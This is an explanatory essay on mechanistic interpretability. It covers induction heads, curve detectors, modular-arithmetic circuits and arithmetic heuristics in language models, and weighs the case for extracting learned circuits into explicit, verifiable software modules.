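# Reusable functions inside neural networks, and the case for turning them into explicit modules

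## What circuits, modules and the four promised gains are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but they do not choose the numbers. A training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network uses them to compute new intermediate results, called activations, for each input.

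Anyone who runs a neural network can record every weight and activation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. Mechanistic interpretability tries to overcome this complexity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. It is usually compared to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has the machine code and wants the source code.

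In some small-scale cases, researchers have found parts of neural networks that copy text, add numbers or keep track of brackets, and some of these parts seem to serve several tasks. This has led to a proposal to extract such functions and rewrite them as ordinary software components, which people could then check, speed up and replace. Judging the proposal requires some idea of what these parts look like inside a real network.

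### How a transformer passes information along

Most of the research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel: every layer reads from it and adds its result back. If h is the stream that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

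h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better the match, the larger the share of attention a position gets. The shares add up to one. The head's output at position t is then

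output(t) = W_O · Σₛ A(t, s) · W_V · hₛ

where A(t, s) is the share that goes to position s, and W_V and W_O are matrices of weights. The formula has two separable halves, as Elhage and colleagues stress. A determines where the information comes from, and the two matrices determine what the head moves and in what form it arrives.

An MLP, by contrast, processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back into the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention heads route and combine information across tokens, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

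### One function in two forms

In the string A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, C is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed B last time. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers make this guess using two attention heads in successive layers.

1. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The stream at C now holds two facts: this token is C, and the token before it was B.
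2. In the next layer, the "induction head" at the final B computes a query that matches any key containing "the token before was B". Only the C in third place has such a key.
3. The induction head moves the identity of that token to the final position, which raises the score for C.

The job needs two layers because the key in step 2 depends on the output of step 1. Single-layer models do fail on *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a benchmark for this behaviour. In a model that solves it, no head had a noticeable score at training step 120. By step 200, the first-layer heads had become previous-token heads and the second-layer heads had become induction heads.

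Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat", the word that followed "cat" earlier. When the current token has occurred before, its identity hardly matters. Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) concludes that such heads implement a simple algorithm rather than storing a table of word pairs.

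A programmer can write the same algorithm down directly:

```
function induction(tokens):
    current = the last token
    for each earlier position i, from latest to first:
        if tokens[i] == current:
            return tokens[i + 1]
    return nothing
```

On A B C A B, the loop steps back from the end, meets B in second place and returns C.

The two forms agree on this string but are not quite the same function. The code returns one token, whereas the heads adjust scores that every other part of the network also affects. If B had occurred twice, followed by different tokens, the code would return the later follower, while the head could spread its attention over both. Large models also do things that the code leaves out. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an openly available model, attend when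 the model reads novels. Positions after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as positions after a single-token match. The main copying heads also selected tokens by content. For example, the model completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

Oskin tested how much of this a plain rule could capture by keeping the copying step and letting rules based only on the text choose which earlier occurrence to copy from. The best rules recovered 53 to 60 percent of what the heads added to a forecast of the model's own predictions. The rule that picked the longest match chose the same occurrence as the heads only about half the time. These results come from one model and one kind of prose. Because Oskin switched off no heads, they measure how well copying forecasts the model's predictions, not what the model depends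 on. Even so, replacing the heads with six lines of code would require accounting for the remaining 40 to 47 percent.

### Circuits and how to test them

The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the word for groups of features in an image-recognition network and the weights that join them. A feature is something the network represents, such as a curve or a wheel. In language models, the parts of a circuit are often whole heads and MLPs.

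Candidate induction heads are fairly easy to find. Researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and give each head two scores, one for attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and one for copying it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored in the top 5 percent on both. That count depends on the cutoff the researchers chose, so it doesn't establish how many induction heads the model has.

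High scores show what a head does on an artificial string, but not whether the network relies on that head. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they remove or overwrite a part and measure how far performance falls. They can set the part's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on an altered input. For example, one could run the model on A D C A B, record the previous-token head's output, and paste it into the original run on A B C A B. The key at C would then contain D instead of B, so the query for B would match nothing and the score for C should drop.

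Ablations of this kind can have large effects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion model kept only a little of its ability. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. But a head can have a large effect without being the whole mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also removed the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head, a comparison that many such studies skip. In one very small model, the measure of in-context learning fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

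Ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers can leave the circuit running and overwrite everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives. Both tests give evidence of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit, or a program extracted from one, reproduces what the original network does. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it should explain, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

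One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars, and found that the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a picture, so later layers can usually tell the two apart, and the network needs fewer neurons. Superposition makes circuits hard to cut out, because removing the neurons that carry one function damages others. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

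Heads show a similar mixture, whatever its cause. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations and found that, of 1,024 heads, 1 was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. These counts depend on the choice of categories, since merging the operations that read nearby tokens made 191 heads nearly pure. The classic induction target drew 1.7 percent of the attention, not counting attention that heads place on tokens with nothing to read.

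### Two claims, four gains

An explicit module is a component with stated inputs, outputs and behaviour that people can run, test and replace on its own. It may be code, a table or a small network. The six-line function above is an explicit module, but the pair of heads is not, because the stream they read from also carries other information and nobody has stated their full behaviour. Extraction means turning a circuit into a module.

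The case for extraction rests on two separate claims. The first is that trained networks often contain small functions that they reuse, meaning that the same circuit does the same computation for more than one task. Showing that two tasks activate the same head does not establish reuse, because the head may do a different computation in each. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads are reused in this sense. Heads that copy sequences might also translate, by matching a word to its counterpart in another language and outputting the translation of whatever followed that counterpart. Olsson and colleagues say that, for large models, their evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning was mainly correlational.

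The second claim is that rewriting such functions as explicit modules brings gains in verification, caching, optimisation and upgrading.

Verification means checking a component against a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Formal verification proves that the component meets the specification on every allowed input, while testing covers only a sample. The induction function must return whatever followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current token, or nothing if there was none. A proof that the loop meets this one-sentence specification would be short, but it would apply to the network only if the network ran the loop in place of its heads.

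Caching means storing a result and looking it up when the same input returns. If a table stored what followed each token the last time it appeared, each call to the function would take a single lookup. This works because the function needs so little information. Caching a head's output would rarely help, because the head's input is the stream at every earlier position, and those numbers rarely repeat exactly unless the whole text does.

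Optimisation reduces the time, memory or energy needed to perform the same function. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier key, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows, while a lookup takes about the same amount at any length. Using a lookup saves computation only if the original heads are switched off, which is safe only if they do nothing else that matters.

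Upgrading means replacing a component with a better one without retraining everything around it. Making the function match two tokens instead of one is a small edit, but later layers adapted to the old output during training and may depend on its quirks.

The first claim could be true and the second false. A network might reuse an induction circuit in a hundred tasks, but the best available code might reproduce too little of it, or the circuit's heads might do so much other work that nobody can remove them. Even a perfect replacement for seven heads in a thousand might save too little computing time to justify the effort.

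Researchers can also add a module before training instead of extracting one from a trained network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) added a dedicated copying component, and its 1.7-billion-parameter models reached the final error of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times faster. This is a gain from a separate component, regardless of which functions ordinary networks contain. The component is only a partial example of an explicit module, because it learns from the network's own activations when and where to copy, and nobody can write its specification in a sentence.

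People who weigh these claims differently hold three views. Some think that networks learn small, recurring functions, as Olah and colleagues proposed, and that researchers should find and extract them. Sceptics reply that the neat examples are exceptions and that most of a network has few clean parts to remove. Others want to build the modules in during training instead. They disagree partly about whether anything in training favours small shared functions, and partly about measurements of how much circuitry different tasks share and how faithfully a program can stand in for a circuit. The remaining question is an engineering one, whether a module really is easier to verify, cache, run fast and replace.

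## The view that networks learn small functions worth taking out

The case for extraction grew out of research on image recognition. Olah and colleagues built their 2020 essay around three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network, and each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits.
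3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Researchers can extract functions from a network only if its features and circuits are real. Universality determines how far the work of understanding one circuit carries over to the next network. If the same circuits kept appearing, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues imagined as a "periodic table of visual features" instead of starting again with each new model. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image networks of different design, along with neurons that detect a boundary between a smooth area and a finely detailed one.

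A function can be universal without being reused, since two networks may each learn a curve detector and use it for only one purpose. Curve detectors show both universality and reuse, at least modestly, because later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces all take input from them.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. Nobody trained it to find curves, but one of its early layers has ten neurons that appear to do so. Each responds most to a curve at one orientation and less as the curve turns toward the next neuron's preferred orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of these neurons, points out that finding curves in natural images is arguably still an unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Much of the appeal of extraction is that a network may have found a method that programmers never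 managed to write.

The researchers tested whether the neurons detect curves or only something that tends to accompany them. Many of the photographs that excite one of the neurons most strongly show clocks, for instance. When the researchers generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, they always got curves. They also drew artificial curves, and found that orientation strongly affected the neurons' responses, while colour had hardly any effect.

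Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 photographs by eye without seeing how the neuron had responded. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and many images that had seemed unrelated did contain faint curves. Still, 45 percent is a lot to attribute to mistakes and noise. The neurons were also fragile, in that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move their activation by several standard deviations.

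The weights are better evidence because they show how the detector works. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to a full detector by a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the path of a curve, so the full detector adds up the evidence for a piece of curve at each point on that path. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the full detector's activation. Rotating the whole pattern gives the weights of the next neuron in the family, so an explanation of one neuron explains most of how all ten work.

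If this account is right, someone who knows it should be able to build the detector without copying the original weights. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, described doing this with a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The natural circuit, which the network learned, has around 50,000 weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared how the artificial and natural neurons responded to drawn curves and concluded that, across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial ones "approximate the natural ones".

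The artificial detectors did not handle colours and textures as the natural ones do. A match on drawn curves also does not show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial neurons in place, which an engineer would want to know. The result was still a neural network, although the procedure for setting its weights was now short and readable.

Researchers have since changed their minds about what the unit is. The ten neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found more curve detectors in those gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for meaningful directions spread over several neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder's features both divide something continuous into pieces. Its method groups directions into blocks. A single block stays active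 for curves at every orientation and represents the orientation as a position on a circle.

An engineer who had extracted ten detectors in 2021 would therefore have chosen an awkward interface. A better module might report one angle and how strongly the image supports it. This strengthens the case that there is something clean to extract, because one circle is simpler than ten overlapping detectors. But it also means people can understand a circuit well enough to rebuild it and still draw its boundaries in the wrong place.

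Curves are also an easy case because they depend on only a few layers. By 2020, Olah's group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. Olah said in the same talk that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

### Modular addition, worked through

It is hard to say whether a rebuilt curve detector is correct because there is no exact standard for what counts as a curve. Modular addition is easier to check because arithmetic has exact answers. The answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, so results wrap around like hours on a clock. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the answer is 1.

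Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and reverse-engineered the result. (Grokking is the sudden improvement on new examples that such networks show long after they have memorised the training examples.) The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a whole number k, which we can call a frequency, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/p. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the calculation, which the network repeats for a handful of frequencies. Writing ω for 2πk/p:

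1. The network looks up cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

   sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute

   cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc)

   and add the result to the score for c.

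A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero or a whole number of turns. The score for c is therefore highest when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer.

For the example, take k = 1. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. In step 2, the cosine of the sum comes out as (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the sine as 0.782. Those are the coordinates of 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. Step 3 then gives these scores:

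| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a narrow margin. With k = 1, the neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. At p = 113, the modulus that Nanda and colleagues used, the margin would be only about 0.0015. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding the scores from a few frequencies widens the margin.

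Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the activations and weights, and by ablating individual frequencies instead of heads or neurons. If the account is right, the network should fail without the frequencies it uses and perform well without the others.

The program that does the same job is one line:

```
return (a + b) % p
```

A fully trained network and this line should agree on every pair of numbers from 0 to p − 1. But the line works for any p, while the network's weights only suit the p it trained on. The network also produces a score for each possible answer instead of just the answer.

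This example has little practical use in itself. Addition was already well understood, and the network does nothing else, so replacing its circuit means replacing the whole network. The advantage in verification is also small, because with p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs, and anyone can check the network by running all of them. Advocates of extraction value the example as a demonstration that training can produce a compact algorithm that nobody designed, and that people can recover all of it from the weights.

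### One algorithm or several

Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same rotation method, so universality did not clearly hold even in this easy test. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that changes to the architecture and training settings could produce a different method. They called the rotation method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza".

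A pizza network averages the positions of a and b on the circle instead of rotating one by the other. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, and the network can work out the sum from that direction. But the average lies closer to the centre the further apart the points are. For frequency k, the score becomes

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

In the example, a and b differ by 2, so the k = 1 scores shrink to 62 percent of their values in the table. When a and b lie almost opposite each other, that frequency contributes almost nothing, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that earlier researchers found that some models without attention use algorithms that don't depend on the trigonometric identities. Because its own transformers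 have attention, the paper assumes they use trigonometric algorithms.

Whether these count as different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) looked for a more general description by training networks on other operations, including the combination of permutations (ways of reordering a list). Matrices can represent such operations, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. Rotation by an angle is the simplest case. The study found that networks used circuits from one family based on these representations, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

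*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, remainders that each give partial information about a number can together identify it. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3 and a remainder of 3 after division by 5. The frequencies in the table work in a similar way. With k = 1, only the answers 0, 1 and 2 have positive scores, and with k = 3, only 1, 3 and 6 do, so 1 is the only answer with a positive score at both frequencies.

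This reconciles the findings by moving to a more abstract level, which is risky. Any two correct programs for modular addition are identical if described abstractly enough, because they give the same answers. The claim about the Chinese Remainder Theorem is more specific than that, since a network could have stored a table of answers instead, but it isn't specific enough for a programmer to predict a particular network's scores. A programmer who needs only the answer can use the same line of code for clock and pizza networks, but one whose later layers use the network's confidence has to know which kind it is.

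Two studies from 2026 extend the pattern to new cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* gave the task to a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, with pictures in place of numbers. In the simplest setting, with one fixed picture for each number, the model converted the pictures into periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities.

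The other study, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), concerns modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had looked for a few key frequencies in networks trained on this task and found all frequencies present, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this impression to the method of analysis. With p = 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0 in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding their positions in that list, counting from zero. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers in this order instead of the usual one, they found only a few key frequencies, which showed that the networks were turning multiplication into addition.

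This result is a good reason not to assume, as sceptics often do, that a network has no clean structure because nobody has found any. The curves in InceptionV1 are another, since the neurons looked more fragmented than the circle behind them. The result is less encouraging about extracting functions routinely. The researchers could find the right ordering because mathematicians had long ago worked out the theory of discrete logarithms, and nobody has such a theory for most of what a language model does. The result also doesn't show reuse, because the addition and multiplication circuits are in separately trained networks.

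Neel Nanda, who led the original work on modular addition, distinguishes a modest version of universality from a bold one. The modest version, as he describes it in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is that similar models with similar tasks and data tend to converge on the same solution. The bold version is that a limited family of circuits captures how networks learn in general, and he thinks it is probably false. Extraction needs only the modest version, because a library of modules that suited one family of models would still be useful.

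### The engineering argument

Finding circuits is a scientific result, and it takes further argument to show that anyone should replace them. The full case combines the circuits research with older ideas about the design of complex systems. It has six premises:

1. Trained networks contain small circuits that carry out functions people can describe.
2. These functions recur, either across tasks within a network or from one network to another.
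3. The circuits interact weakly enough with the rest of the network that people can remove them without much damage.
4. A module with a stated interface can reproduce what a circuit contributes.
5. People can improve such a module without touching the rest of the system, and the freedom to do so is valuable.
6. It is much easier to prove things about code than about weights.

The conclusion is that people should use networks to discover functions and then run the functions as code.

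The premise about weak interaction goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect each other much more strongly than the subsystems affect one another. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently. He argued that complex systems in nature tend to have this form, and illustrated why with two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer interrupts, the unfinished piece falls apart. One watchmaker builds stable assemblies of ten parts and joins those together, so he loses little work when interrupted. The other builds each watch in one go. Simon calculated that if there is a one percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

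The story may not apply to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and never has to start again from loose parts. Near decomposability therefore needs to be measured in a trained network, for example by removing a circuit and testing unrelated abilities. If those abilities usually get worse, the premise is false, even if the circuit looks neat on its own.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a program that builds an index. The first has a module for each processing step, and nearly all of them depend on how the program stores its text, so changing the storage format means editing most of the program. In the second, a single module handles storage and hides the details from the rest of the program, so only that module has to change. Parnas concludes that each module should hide a decision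 that is likely to change, a principle known as information hiding.

A transformer breaks this principle almost completely. Every layer writes to the residual stream, and later layers can depend on any accidental detail of what earlier layers wrote. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, call this kind of problem entanglement and trace it to training, which optimises all the parts together for a single objective. They quote the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" from earlier research on maintaining machine-learning systems.

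They propose putting explicit, checkable boundaries between components, so that a company could, for example, update an approval rule in an office assistant and retest only the affected part. The paper is a design proposal, and the assistant is an imagined one. The entanglement it describes is also a problem for extraction, because it makes modules more useful but makes it less likely that people can cut any out of a network that has already been trained. An extracted module would have to reproduce a circuit's intended output and also preserve the behaviour of the layers that use that output. Oskin's rules for the copying heads in Mistral-7B captured only part of what the heads do, which is an early sign that this may be hard.

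Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on replaceable parts in *Design Rules* (2000), a study of modularity in the computer industry. They treat each module as an option, because a designer can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Suppose that redesigning a whole system changes its value by a random amount that averages zero, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. A designer who keeps only improvements gains about 0.4σ on average. Now divide the system into j independent modules that share the same total variance. Each has a standard deviation of σ/√j, and the designer can accept or reject each new module separately. The expected gain becomes

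j × 0.4 × σ/√j = 0.4σ√j

With 25 modules, that is five times as much. The designer no longer has to reject a good part because it came with a bad one.

The formula itself is mathematics, but applying it to neural networks depends on empirical assumptions that could be wrong. One is that a better module will still be better once installed, which may not hold if later layers rely on the old circuit's quirks. The formula also leaves out the work of creating the boundaries and testing each combination, which Baldwin and Clark count separately. And modularity helps only if someone can find a better version of a module, which nobody is going to do for `(a + b) % p`.

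Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They propose using neural networks for learning, which they are good at, and then using automated tools to extract the learned algorithms and rewrite them as code. A machine would also produce a proof that the code meets its specification, and only the proven code would be used. Checking a proof is a simple mechanical task even when finding it is very hard, so people would not need to trust whatever system wrote the code or the proof. Tegmark has also worked on the extraction step with Michaud, Liao and colleagues in *Opening the AI black box*, which presents a method for automatically turning small recurrent networks into Python programs.

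Experiments can refute the assumption that the useful functions have specifications, even though they can't refute a valid proof about code. The specification for modular addition takes one line: c must lie between 0 and p − 1, and a + b − c must be a multiple of p. Nobody has a specification for curve detection. The natural neurons are useful partly because they respond to faint, broken and textured curves, and nobody has independently stated what that response should be.

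Learned functions are most worth extracting when programmers could not have written them, but proving that a function works requires people to specify exactly what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal therefore works best on problems whose solutions are easy to define but hard to find, such as some problems in mathematics and scheduling. It is not known how much of what a large network has learned fits this description, and the examples of curve detectors and modular addition are not enough to tell.

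## The view that networks have few clean parts to take out

Arithmetic ought to be one of the easiest functions to find in a language model and replace. Its specification is short, programmers already have the code, and small networks trained only on modular addition learn a compact method that people can read from the weights. Sceptics reply that those small networks had only one task to learn. A language model learns arithmetic from scattered examples in ordinary text while learning thousands of other things, and training rewards correct answers regardless of the method used.

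Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that arithmetic in language models was untidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they looked inside four openly available models, mainly Llama 3 8B, as the models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. In their view, the models neither follow a general algorithm, like the one children learn for written subtraction, nor look up memorised answers.

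### Finding the rules

Llama 3 8B has a separate token for each whole number below 1,000, so the prompt takes four tokens and the answer takes one. To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different sum, then measured how far the probabilities shifted toward that sum's answer.

Only a few heads had much effect. Three of them were used in all four operations. One copied the first number to the final position, another copied the operator, and the third copied the second number. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the right answer kept nearly all of its score relative to the top-scoring token, for a faithfulness of 0.96.

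They then tested single neurons. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5 percent of the total, was enough for the model to do the sums. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, and many plots had a recognisable shape. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the sums that activated the neuron most, and 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

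The 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds. "The first number is even" applies to about half of all sums, so a neuron whose activity didn't depend on evenness would still match it about half the time. The researchers also had many rules to choose from, since the 11 divisors they tried allow 83 remainder rules for the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories by what people can recognise.

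Ablation gives firmer evidence. For each sum, the researchers used the numbers and the answer to predict which neurons the model would rely on, then removed them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Removing all the neurons for a single rule in Llama 3 8B had less effect. Accuracy on the relevant sums fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

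### One sum worked through

Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68. The first belongs to the layer-24 neuron, and the other two illustrate types of rule the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
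| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 31 fit the first rule, 100 fit the second and 333 fit the third. The only number that fits all three is 158.

A neuron can apply such a rule before the network has computed the answer. It can estimate the range by giving the first number a positive weight and the second a negative one. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 8, and the network's first MLP already supplies last-digit features, including a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8.

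In the real model, neurons boost answers by different amounts, and some fail to respond when their rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the sums it got wrong, but their total boost to the right answer was slightly smaller. The model had enough rules for these sums but applied them too weakly.

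This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extract modules. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 has a clear specification, but its function isn't useful on its own. The useful function, subtraction, exists only in the combined effect of thousands of neurons.

### Circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that these neurons are more organised than the word "bag" suggests, and that separate groups of them compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. This would be surprising in Llama 3 8B because it receives 347 as a single token, with nothing to mark the separate digits.

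To find the groups, the researchers looked for neurons whose activation depends on one column of the sum. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a units neuron should respond similarly to all three. They then copied activations from one sum into another. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231, but when they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (which is 773), it answered 573.

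On additions in Llama 3 8B, the transplant produced exactly the predicted answer in 51 percent of cases for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. When the transplant failed, the model often kept its original answer, but transplanting the units in the smaller model sometimes changed the tens as well.

The groups are also large. On average, 60.3 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit circuits, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Much of the difference probably comes from the selection method, which picks out neurons that carry information about a digit whether or not the answer depends on them. The 100 top-ranked neurons for each digit also overlapped by only 9 to 20 percent between addition and subtraction.

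Both accounts could be partly right. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 follows one of Nikankin's rules and could also belong to a units circuit. A neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 is harder to assign to a circuit for a single digit, because it responds to the rough size of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier research that found one pathway in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

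### A set of rules or an algorithm in pieces

Accuracy alone can't settle the disagreement. Llama 3 8B got all of Baeumel's test additions right, but a large enough set of rules could do that as well as an algorithm could. The fact that the answer emerges from several weak contributions doesn't settle it either, because the same is true of networks trained on modular addition. People call these networks' method an algorithm because one short formula predicts all the scores.

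This suggests looking for a formula that does the same for a language model. The 3,200 neurons would be pieces of an algorithm if a few parameters predicted which ranges, remainders and digits they respond to, and how strongly, but a collection of rules if each neuron needed its own description. Nobody can prove that no such formula exists. Modular multiplication looked messy until researchers put the numbers in the right order, and the categories in the bag of heuristics may be a poor choice, as the original order was.

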